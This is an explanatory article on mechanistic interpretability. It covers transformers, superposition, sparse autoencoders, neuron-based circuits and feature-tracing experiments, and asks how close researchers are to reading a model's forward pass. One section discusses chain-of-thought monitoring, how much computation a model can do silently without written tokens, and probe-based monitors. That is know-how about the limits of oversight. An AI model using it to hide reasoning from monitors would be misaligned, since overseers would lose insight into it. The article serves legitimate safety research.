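# How far interpretability is from reading what a language model is thinking during a forward pass

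## What a forward pass is and what it would mean to read one

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and computes, for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Each run of this computation is called a forward pass. After each pass, software picks a fragment according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again, so a reply of five hundred fragments takes about five hundred forward passes. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to explain what the network has computed at a given point in a pass and how it got from the text to the prediction.

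Anyone who holds a model's files can print every parameter (the fixed numbers that training produced) and every activation (the numbers the network computes on a particular text). Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares this to a neuroscientist having a perfect map of someone's brain and an electrode on every neuron. Even with all those numbers, a researcher cannot predict how the model will respond to a new prompt.

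### One prompt through a transformer

Almost all current language models use an architecture called the transformer. The prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" is a convenient example for seeing how it works. The example comes from *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, a 2026 commentary that the AI company Anthropic invited from an outside interpretability researcher.

A tokenizer first splits the text into words or fragments called tokens. Suppose each word here is one token, so there are six positions. The network looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream at its position, and every later layer reads from the stream and adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own.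 At any depth, the stream is the original token vector plus everything earlier layers have added. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

Two kinds of layer do the adding. Attention layers move information between positions. Each contains several attention heads, and each head scores the current position and all earlier ones for relevance, then copies over a weighted mix of what it finds there. MLP layers (the letters stand for multi-layer perceptron) work at each position separately. They compare the vector with a large number of learned patterns, one per neuron, and each neuron that responds adds an output vector of its own. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, the stream x at position i changes like this:

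x_mid = x + Attn(x at positions 1 to i)

x_new = x_mid + g(x_mid · W_in) · W_out

W_in and W_out are matrices the network learns in training, and g is a simple non-linear function. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 layers, each with an attention block followed by an MLP block.

In the example, attention carries the information "the previous token is Michael" to the position of "Jordan". MLP layers at that position use the combination to look up information stored in the model about the man, including basketball, Chicago and much else. The lookup has to be this broad because attention only reaches backwards, so nothing at the "Jordan" position can depend on the word "sport", which comes later. At the last position, "of", attention heads fetch the relevant part of this information. A final matrix, the unembedding, turns the vector at that position into one score for each token in the vocabulary.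 The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, and "basketball" gets the highest one.

### What counts as thinking

A model may use a concept during a forward pass that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. For example, a model that completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8" has presumably settled on a spider along the way. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) reports finding a pattern for "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as it processed this prompt. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant" and let the pass continue, the top answer changed from 8 to 6.

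The replacement provides most of the evidence that the model uses the pattern. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language summary of the work, uses the comparison of a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. A pattern for "spider" might likewise only reflect a computation that runs elsewhere. If so, editing it would not change the answer.

A forward pass contains "thinking", in the sense used here, to the extent that the network computes intermediate variables that appear in neither the input nor the output and that change the output when someone alters them. This definition leaves open whether the model has experiences, and Anthropic's researchers take no position on that question.

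The researchers also ran the swap on 50 two-step factual prompts, each time with a randomly chosen substitute from the same category. The answer that fitted the substitute ranked first in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The failures are hard to interpret because the model may have reached its answer without the intermediate, or the researchers' pattern may have matched only part of how the model stores it.

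One pass can hold several such variables in sequence. Opus 4.5 correctly completes "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49, and the values appear in the order of the calculation: 21 about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 somewhat deeper, and 49 only near the end.

A forward pass is different from a chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, which spans many passes. Within one pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, through a fixed number of layers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that a transformer can bring a result from a late layer back to an early one only by writing it as a token, which becomes input to the next pass. A sufficiently long chain of dependent steps must therefore go through the text at some point, which is part of the case for monitoring what models write. This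 constraint is specific to the architecture, though, and the paper notes that researchers have begun to explore designs that reason in vectors and need not put anything into words.

Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* measures the silent part of a model's computation as the longest path that passes through no readable bottleneck, such as a written token. How much useful work a model can do along that path has to be tested. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models without written reasoning and estimated the length of task, in human working time, that they could complete half the time. According to the summary published by MATS, a fellowship programme for AI safety research, the figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in mid-2026 was over three minutes, and for the leading models it had doubled roughly every year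 for six years. The estimate covers what models could do silently, though some write out their reasoning even when they don't need to.

### Variables and algorithms

Reading a forward pass could mean identifying the variables present in it, or identifying the algorithm that computes and uses them. The reviewer of Anthropic's paper calls these variable interpretability and algorithm interpretability. A prompt from the review shows why succeeding at one does not guarantee success at the other.

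Suppose a model is given the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", and a method finds "France" in the middle layers and "Paris" in later ones. Two different algorithms could produce much the same findings. The more obvious one has two steps, from champagne to France and from France to its capital. In the other, the model activates a general direction for French things, computes in parallel that the answer should be a capital city, and adds the two together. The sum could give "Paris" without the model ever looking up the capital of France.

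Anthropic's researchers have evidence against the shortcut, at least for the prompts they tested. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the answer. If the model had relied on a single shared "Frenchness", both swaps should have worked at the same depth. This further experiment was necessary because the list of variables alone was consistent with both explanations.

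A model may not take its steps in the order a person would, or use the same method. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) examines the common assumption that each step of a multi-step question has its own place in the sequence of layers, and describes cases in which a model seems to recall the later fact directly. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) give the example of a small transformer that had learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. It used a method based on Fourier transforms, which decompose a signal into waves, where a person would add and carry. Researchers recognised the method only in retrospect.

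How much a reader loses by reading only the variables, and not the algorithm, depends on the purpose. The reviewer holds that reading an AI's mind would basically mean reading this working memory of intermediate results. That seems right if the purpose is to notice that a model is using a certain concept. Sharkey and colleagues set a more demanding standard, on which understanding a network's decision-making means being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs seems to require some grasp of the algorithm.

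### Features, circuits and the means of finding them

A *feature* is a unit of a model's internal representation. It is usually a direction in the space of activations that researchers take to stand for one concept, such as "spider" or "inside a parenthesis". The definition is loose. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions and did not fully commit to any.

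It would be convenient if each neuron corresponded to one feature. Mostly it does not: a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, which means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. In a space of two dimensions only two directions can be at right angles to each other, but many more can be nearly so if the space has thousands. A network can therefore assign features to directions that overlap slightly. The price is interference. If each feature j has strength x_j and a direction W_j of length one, then measuring the activation along direction W_i returns

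x_i + Σ x_j (W_i · W_j), summed over all other features j,

and everything after the first term is noise from other features. The noise stays small as long as few features are active at once. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a miniature network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active, it stored more than two, at angles to one another.

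A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo this compression. It rebuilds a model's activations as the sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Researchers hope that the dictionary's entries match the model's own features. The training doesn't require an entry to mean anything to a person, so people (or other models) label the entries afterwards by looking at the text that activates them.

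A circuit is a set of units, and the causal links between them, that together produce a given behaviour. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) builds circuits from interpretable features, because whole neurons and attention heads mix several meanings, which makes circuits built from them hard to interpret. In such a circuit for the spider prompt, features for webs and animals might activate a "spider" feature, which would combine with a feature for counting legs to produce the output "8".

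Attribution estimates which links matter. Older methods divide responsibility for an output among the words of the input, often using the gradient, which measures how much the output would shift if each input changed slightly. Ferrando and colleagues caution that popular methods of this kind disagree with one another. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues apply attribution to internal features to produce a graph of the steps between prompt and answer. The graph describes a more interpretable stand-in for the model, so Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, treat such graphs as hypotheses about the real model.

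Researchers test the hypothesis by intervening in the original model. They remove, boost or swap an activation, as in the exchange of spider for ant, and check whether the output changes as predicted. This test can mislead because other components sometimes take over the work of one that has been switched off, an effect known as self-repair, which can make a component that mattered look unimportant.

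### What a reliable reading requires

An account of a forward pass has to be *legible*, meaning that a person can describe its units and the links between them in words that explain the output. A printout of every activation is accurate but not legible. Because layers only add to the residual stream, one can also split the final score for "basketball" into direct contributions from each attention head and MLP layer, leaving aside a rescaling step. This split follows from the algebra, but a long table of contributions from parts that nobody can describe explains very little.

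The account also has to be true of the model. The working standard is that it is *causally verified*, meaning that someone has tested its predictions about interventions on the original network and found that they hold. There is a tradeoff between legibility and truth. Lindsey and colleagues prune their graphs and group the remaining nodes by hand so that a reader can follow the diagram, and they acknowledge that this loses information.

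*Coverage* is the share of a stated set of prompts, or of a model's computation, for which a method gives an account that is both legible and causally verified. A few striking examples are little evidence of coverage, since researchers tend to publish the cases that worked. Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies existence proofs and estimate that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Any such figure depends on the choice of prompts and on how strictly one judges the results. Naturalistic prompts, taken from ordinary text or real use, are a harder and more relevant test than sentences written to show off a mechanism.

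In *Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small's Residual Stream* (2024), David Udell asked whether this degree of interpretability "just abounds" in models trained on real text. Researchers have found legible accounts that hold up under intervention for chosen prompts. They don't yet know how much ordinary text would yield such accounts if they applied the same standards of legibility and causal verification to unselected prompts.

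## The units of reading: neurons and learned features

The most obvious unit for reading a forward pass is the neuron. The neurons of the MLP layers are already part of the model, so nobody has to train anything to find them. In most recent language models, a neuron compares the incoming vector x with two learned patterns, w_gate and w_up, and computes its activation h from both:

h = SiLU(w_gate · x) × (w_up · x), with SiLU(z) = z · σ(z)

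The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If x points away from the gate pattern, the first factor is close to zero and the neuron contributes almost nothing. Otherwise the neuron adds h times a fixed output vector to the residual stream. Because the second factor can be negative, a neuron can push the stream along its output vector or in the opposite direction. Researchers call these the neuron's two poles and often describe them separately. Reading a neuron means describing what makes each pole fire and how its output affects the rest of the pass.

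### Why researchers gave up on neurons

A polysemantic neuron responds to several things with no apparent connection. In the most famous example, one neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models looked even harder to interpret. In 2023 Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a small one-layer model on a 14-point scale, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, recalls both figures in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). He has changed his mind about what such results show.

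Superposition seemed to explain why a single neuron can respond to unrelated concepts, but it was discouraging for anyone trying to read neurons. If a network saves space by combining concepts that rarely occur together, then cats and cars share a neuron only because they seldom interfere with each other, and training could just as well have paired cats with contract law. The grouping would then reveal almost nothing about how the network uses either concept, and researchers would have to separate the concepts before they could study any of them.

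### Training a sparse autoencoder

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) attempt this untangling. Between the activation vector x that goes in and the rebuilt copy x̂ that comes out, an SAE has a list f of feature activations, which is much longer than x. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, worked with SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, that have eight features for every dimension of x. In the classic version, the two halves of the SAE compute

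f = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so each feature is either off or on to some positive degree. The b terms are learned offsets. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and x̂ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the activation of its feature, plus the offset. Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise the following quantity over a very large sample of activations:

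L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |f_i|

The first term is the squared distance between the original vector and the copy. On its own it would not produce anything useful, because with more features than dimensions, endless combinations of directions rebuild x perfectly, and most of them mean nothing. The second term penalizes the total strength of all active features, so that a copy made from a few features is penalized less than one made from thousands. A higher constant λ gives this penalty more weight relative to the first term, which results in fewer active features and a less accurate copy. Researchers also hold the directions to a fixed length, since otherwise training could avoid the penalty by making the activations tiny and the directions long.

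The penalty uses the sum of feature activations because the more natural choice, the number of active features, changes in jumps, and this kind of training needs quantities that change smoothly. Penalizing the sum also weakens features that should be active. Some later designs avoid this by keeping only a fixed number of the strongest features. Transcoders, a related type of network, learn to imitate what an MLP layer computes, and researchers use the cross-layer kind to build attribution graphs.

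The early results were impressive. The median score for features, sampled across their range of activation strengths, was 12, on the same scale where the median neuron had scored 0. But the objective L only rewards rebuilding the vector x from few parts. It has no term for meaning or for what the model goes on to do with x. Researchers hoped that the parts that made rebuilding x easiest would be the ones the model used.

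### Trouble with learned features

An SAE never reconstructs an activation perfectly. The true activation is x = x̂ + ε, where x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction and ε is an error that no feature accounts for. The model may rely on some of that error, which researchers can test by replacing x with x̂ during a forward pass and measuring how much worse the predictions get. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting a leading SAE at a single layer usually reduced a model's performance to that of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Studying circuits of features requires SAEs at several layers at once, which could reduce performance further.

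Papers rarely made the damage look this large, which Bushnaq attributes to their use of a linear scale. Loss, the standard measure of how far off a model's predictions are, falls quickly at the start of training and very slowly later. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 therefore undoes far more training than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0. Leo Gao, who has worked on large SAEs at OpenAI, basically agreed, and added that how explainable the features are should count as well as how good the copy is. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, thought the point seemed true but said it is hard to find the right curve for converting loss into computing power.

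SAEs also differ from one training run to the next. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations and changed only the random starting values. For an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B and a dictionary of about 131,000 features, only around 30% of the features turned up across runs. The remaining features need not be spurious, since two dictionaries can divide the same information differently. But if so, it is hard to argue that either dictionary is the list of the model's own concepts.

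The sparsity penalty can distort individual features too. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short". When the model processes "short", both should be active, but building the starts-with-S component into the direction for "short" and leaving the general feature off lowers the penalty. Researchers call this absorption. The general feature then appears to detect all words starting with S but misses some of them, and a list of its strongest activations would not show which words it misses.

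*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that SAEs and several other interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that predicted the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to match by chance.

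*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on Pythia, a family of open language models, with SAEs trained on versions of the same models whose parameters had been replaced with random numbers. An automated system wrote a description of each feature from texts that activated it, then tested whether the description predicted the feature's behaviour on other texts. The features of the random networks scored about as well as those of the trained ones.

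A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find features with accurate descriptions even in an untrained network, because the network still passes its input along in scrambled form. For example, the SAE can find a direction that is active whenever the current word is "dog", and "fires on the word dog" describes it accurately. Such a feature reflects the text rather than anything the model learned to do with it. A good description score is therefore weak evidence that a feature matters to the model's computation. The score is stronger evidence when the same procedure does clearly worse on an untrained network.

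SAE features also did badly in practical use. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, which compared two ways of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. The first was a linear probe, one of the simplest classifiers. It computes σ(w · x + b) from an activation x, with w and b learned from labelled examples of harmful and harmless prompts. The second was a probe of the same kind whose input was only a few selected SAE features. The team trained both on some datasets and tested them on others that differed in kind, because a monitor in real use will receive prompts unlike those it was trained on.

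The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar data. A probe restricted to a single SAE feature could not fit its training examples. With about 20 features, the SAE probe handled familiar data but did clearly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar data. Training SAEs specifically on chat text closed about half the gap.

The single-feature result matters most for reading a forward pass. The ordinary probe found one direction in the activations that separates harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly, and no entry in the dictionary matched it. Unlike a probe, which needs labels and detects only what it was trained to detect, a dictionary might contain a concept that nobody thought to look for. The comparison did not test this advantage. The team found SAEs useful for spotting misleading patterns in datasets, but still moved away from basic research on them. By December,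 *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025) described a broader turn from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving safety problems directly and measuring progress on them.

### The return to neurons

Other researchers went back to the neurons and found that part of the SAEs' advantage had come from an uneven comparison. Earlier work on circuits often compared features with "neurons" that were actually the coordinates of the MLP layer's output. By that point a matrix has already mixed the contributions of all the neurons, and a single coordinate has no special role. Arora and colleagues used the activations h before the mixing.

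Their main test was subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". For each type of unit, they selected the k units with the most influence on this preference, fixed every other unit of that type at its average value, and measured how much of the preference survived. Using activations instead of outputs made the necessary circuits about a hundred times smaller. A better method for estimating influence then closed most of the remaining gap with SAE features. About 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the preference. The test is narrow, with four sentence templates and 40 held-out pairs for each, but it shows that neurons can give circuits as compact as those from SAE features, without reconstruction error.

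In his essay, Cammarata argues more broadly that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition, including a circuit that he and Chris Olah published. He blames InceptionV1's unreadable late layers on faults in the architecture and on weak tools. When he retrained the model with the same size and data but with ordinary architectural improvements, 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's report on the essay, he now thinks the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both share.

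He attributes most of the other apparent polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron extends from one pattern to related ones during training. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and eventually also to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final list of triggers might well conclude that they were unrelated.

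In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles do mainly one thing, though many also respond to a few close relatives of it. About 7% do two connected things, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. He lists many caveats, including that the numbers depend on the layer, on what counts as one thing, and above all on how weak an activation must be to be ignored. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds strongly to the ship but also weakly to things such as other voyages and steam engines. He offers the 90% as a rough guide, and it is not comparable to OpenAI's 1.7% because the models, tools and standard of success are different.

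A neuron can also seem to mix unrelated concepts when judged by what makes it fire, but have a clear effect on the model's output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the Gospel of John. In both cases, it pushes the model towards the word "John". An existing automatic description of when the neuron fires did not mention John. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

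A neuron that responds to unrelated inputs can still make one intelligible contribution, which considerably weakens the case against neurons. But this doesn't establish that the contribution explains the model's choice. For example, a neuron that adds "John" is easy to label, but labeling it doesn't explain how the model computed that John was the right answer.

### What Goodfire's tests measure

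*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of the model's MLP layers consists of many small MLPs, called experts. For every token, a router chooses a few experts to run, in addition to a shared expert that always runs.

Their first result is that most neuron activations hardly matter. When they set the weakest 92.2% of expert activations to zero in each forward pass, the model's loss rose by 2.9%. This kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts, a selection that changes from token to token. The damage was smaller than Bushnaq reported from inserting a single SAE. But his warning about loss applies here too, because the last few percent of loss are the hardest for training to remove. The test also measures only sparsity,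 meaning how few neurons the model needs on a given token, and not whether a person can make sense of those neurons.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, points out that Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert untouched. Counting its neurons, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. This is partly a matter of the chosen rule, since ranking all the neurons together brings the share needed for the same loss down to 12%.

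That study also measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed per token to keep loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The same happened in the other three families of ordinary models (those that aren't mixture-of-experts), although the increase in number ranged from 1.4-fold in Granite to about sixfold in Qwen3. Larger models therefore need a smaller share of their neurons per token but leave more neurons to examine, and the number matters more than the share to someone trying to follow one forward pass.

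Expert neurons may also look selective partly because of the router. If an expert receives mostly legal text, its neurons will look specialised in law however they respond to that text. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. It did not check the model Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself, so the explanation may not hold for that model.

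In their second test, Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on a neuron and write a short description of when it fires. A separate judge model then used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the comparison was random text.

Using random passages for comparison makes the test easier. One of the paper's examples is a neuron for Colorado. A random passage will almost never mention Colorado or anything close to it, so even the description "something about American geography" would let the judge tell most of the passages apart. A harder test would use passages about Utah, or passages about Colorado that don't activate the neuron. The description would then have to capture what does and doesn't activate the neuron, as well as its topic. Features in untrained networks can also earn good description scores, so running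 the same test on an untrained network's neurons would show how much of the 95% reflects anything the model has learned.

The third test is more demanding. Tigges and colleagues first switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse. Then they asked a model that had only the description to estimate the neuron's activation token by token, and put these estimates in place of the real values. The score is the share of the damage this repaired:

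recovery = (L_off − L_simulated) / (L_off − L_ceiling)

Here L_off is the loss with the neuron switched off, L_simulated is the loss with the estimated activations, and L_ceiling is the lowest loss the repair could have reached. The result was 73%. To score well, a description has to predict roughly how strongly the neuron fires and on which word, and its mistakes count in proportion to how much they raise the model's loss. This figure is therefore the best evidence of the three that the descriptions are about something the model uses.

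The 73% is a share of the damage that could be repaired, so the share of all the damage may be lower. The simulation covers only strong activations, and the figure is for replacing one neuron, while a forward pass uses many thousands together. If descriptions replaced all of them, each layer would receive slightly wrong inputs from the layer before. These errors could build up or partly cancel out, and the 73% figure doesn't measure their combined effect.

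Tigges and colleagues also used the descriptions to write new texts, some of which made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Vague or mistaken descriptions would be unlikely to lead to such texts. The test provides little evidence about weak activations, but they make no strong claims about those. They locate most of a neuron's influence in its extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and report that descriptions become more precise as activations become stronger. Their claim that most neurons have a single role, or one that far outweighs the others, is also about causally important activations.

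### Objections to the claim that networks are clean

Critics responded to Cammarata's essay in October, before the technical paper came out. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University told MIT Technology Review that the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. The first criticism is now somewhat weaker, because Tigges and colleagues have since measured sparsity and the quality of descriptions, and Shone and Dunlap reached a similar view of neurons with different methods. The second still holds to the extent that the problem was always to explain what a model does, with labelling its parts as a means to that end.

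Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation that studies how to explain neural networks formally, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. His figure and Cammarata's 90% differ by a factor of thousands, but both could be right because they measure different things. Cammarata is estimating the share of neuron poles with one recognisable job. Hilton is estimating how much of the whole model anyone understands, which would have to include how the parts work together to produce outputs. Similarly, a person could know what nearly every component on a circuit board does without knowing what the device computes. It is hard to say whether 0.01% is the right order of magnitude, since there is no agreed unit for measuring understanding.

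Nanda called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. Cammarata conceded that some readers had taken his claims too far, that the good news is not a full solution, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. Much of the dispute, then, is about how much a list of well-described neurons explains.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises another objection, asking which prompts and documents Goodfire drew its conclusions from. It proposes that an explanation should tell us more about the model's behaviour than reading the prompt would. This is a good standard, since we learn nothing new when a neuron for Colorado fires on a text about Colorado. The post suggests harder material, such as nonsense text, attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and invented patterns that the model has to learn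 from the prompt itself. Readability on such material would matter more for safety than readability on typical documents, because unexpected behaviour is most likely when the input is unfamiliar.

The results on practical use are mixed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons to detect harmful text, without training anything on labelled examples. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labels. Google DeepMind found much the same weakness in SAE features, though neurons, unlike SAE features, need no extra training. Steering the models' behaviour with neurons also worked about as well as steering it with trained methods.

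### From readable units to a readable computation

Researchers at Transluce, the laboratory behind much of the paper by Arora and colleagues, argued for neurons as the unit of reading before Goodfire did. They also identified the main obstacle, which is that there are "still too many neurons in a reasonably comprehensive circuit" for a person to interpret easily.

Their best example illustrates the difficulty. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas. After they had excluded 12 neurons from their circuits by hand, automatic tracing found 257 neurons with a large influence on the answer. They picked 23 of these with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Strengthening or suppressing a group changed the model's top answer in the expected way for every group except "state",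 where the top answer stayed the same. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capitals of other states.

This is good evidence that the 23 neurons do roughly what their labels describe. But they make up only about 9% of the traced neurons, and the researchers chose them because their descriptions made sense. The other 234 also influenced the answer. Some may repeat the same steps, and others may be part of a shortcut or a second route to Austin that the diagram leaves out. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Those neurons mostly related to the fact, so each can be read, but no short chain of them carries the fact.

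The connections outnumber the neurons. On the subject-verb task, Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 most influential neurons and had to keep about 100,000 connections between them to preserve a little over 80% of the model's preference. Labels for the neurons would fit in a short document, but a list of the connections would fill a long book, just to explain the choice between a singular and a plural verb. Training models to have sparse weights is one attempt to reduce this number, but it doesn't help with models already in use.

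Labels on separate units may also fail to predict what the units do together. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested the assumption that a direction in activation space stands for one concept, with more of the direction meaning more of the concept. He trained a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. He also found pairs of vectors that each steered towards one task but, when added together, steered towards an unrelated one. These results show that later layers can respond to a sum in a way that nobody would guess from its parts, and every neuron works by adding its output vector to a sum. But Hewitt built these vectors to behave this way, so they don't show that a model's ordinary activations do the same.

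Neurons belong only to the MLP layers, while attention moves information between words. Arora and colleagues trace influence between neurons by treating the attention pattern on each prompt as fixed and following what passes through it. Their circuit for the Dallas question can therefore show that information about Texas reached the position where the model had to answer, but not why an attention head attended to Dallas.

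## First attempts to trace feature circuits in ordinary sentences

Researchers began joining SAE features into circuits while these features were still the favoured unit. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) gave an early and influential example in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They trained SAEs on the residual stream of Pythia-70M, a six-layer model, and started from a feature in the last layer that is active inside parentheses and makes a closing parenthesis more likely. They took 20 passages on which this feature was at least half as strong as its maximum, switched off each feature of the previous layer in turn, and ranked those features by how much the starting feature weakened. They then repeated the procedure on the top-ranked features, which gave a tree running back through the model. Its earlier layers contained features for things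 that tend to come before a closing parenthesis, such as dates and acronyms.

The tree is easy to read, but it only explains why one hand-picked feature becomes active on passages chosen because it was active, not why the model predicted a particular token in a particular text. The features also missed much of what the model used. When the researchers replaced the activations in layer 2 with the SAE's reconstruction of them, the model's perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between) rose from 25 to 40.

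David Udell had been working on controlling models by editing their activations. In *LLM Mindreading*, the introduction to a series of posts, he complains that this kind of control is "blind" to what happens inside a forward pass, so researchers have to guess at the structure from the results. The parenthesis tree suggested a way to see that structure directly. In July 2024, Udell argued that if circuits this readable are common in models trained on real text, then high-quality mind-reading is already possible. If they aren't, looking for them would at least show how far off it is.

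### Removing one feature at a time

For *Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small’s Residual Stream*, Udell used the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers, and he placed an SAE on the residual stream at each of them. He then fixed a prompt and removed the features one by one. If feature i has activation f_i and direction v_i, removing it changes the stream from x to

x′ = x − f_i v_i

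This subtracts only the feature's contribution and leaves in place the part of x that the SAE fails to reconstruct, so the SAE's errors don't distort the result. After each removal he let the pass continue to the next layer and recorded how much every feature there had changed. Each change is a candidate link, with a size and a sign. He kept the strongest links between each pair of layers and discarded any that didn't form part of a longer path. The procedure is slow because each dictionary has more than 10,000 entries, and each one needs a separate altered pass.

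His main example was "Copyright (C". GPT-2 small gives a closing parenthesis an 82.3% probability of coming next, and no other token reaches 1%. The method returned four separate paths. One consisted of features for being inside parentheses, two of features for words that begin with C, and one of features for acronyms. The paths look like competing guesses about the next token, because the acronym path pushed down two late features that one of the C-word paths pushed up.

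If these labels are right, removing a path should have a predictable effect on other prompts that require the same concept. Udell tested this on three new prompts. As a control, he removed the same number of features from the same layers, taking the first entry in each dictionary. The drops are in percentage points.

| Path removed | New prompt | Top next token | Drop without the traced path | Drop without the control path |
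|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parentheses | In a Lisp dialect, every expression begins with ( and ends with | ")", 42.2% | 42.2 | 3.0 |
| C-words, first path | According to a new report from C | "NET", 14.9% | 14.9 | 14.8 |
| C-words, second path | According to a new report from C | "NET", 14.9% | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| Acronyms | Foreign Direct Investment (F | "DI", 99.9% | 80.7 | 1.5 |

The parenthesis result is impressive. The closing parenthesis fell to about zero, tokens that combine it with a full stop or comma also disappeared, and an opening parenthesis gained 32.6 points. Removing the acronym path had an equally sensible effect. "irms" gained the most, as if the F now began "Firms" instead of the abbreviation FDI.

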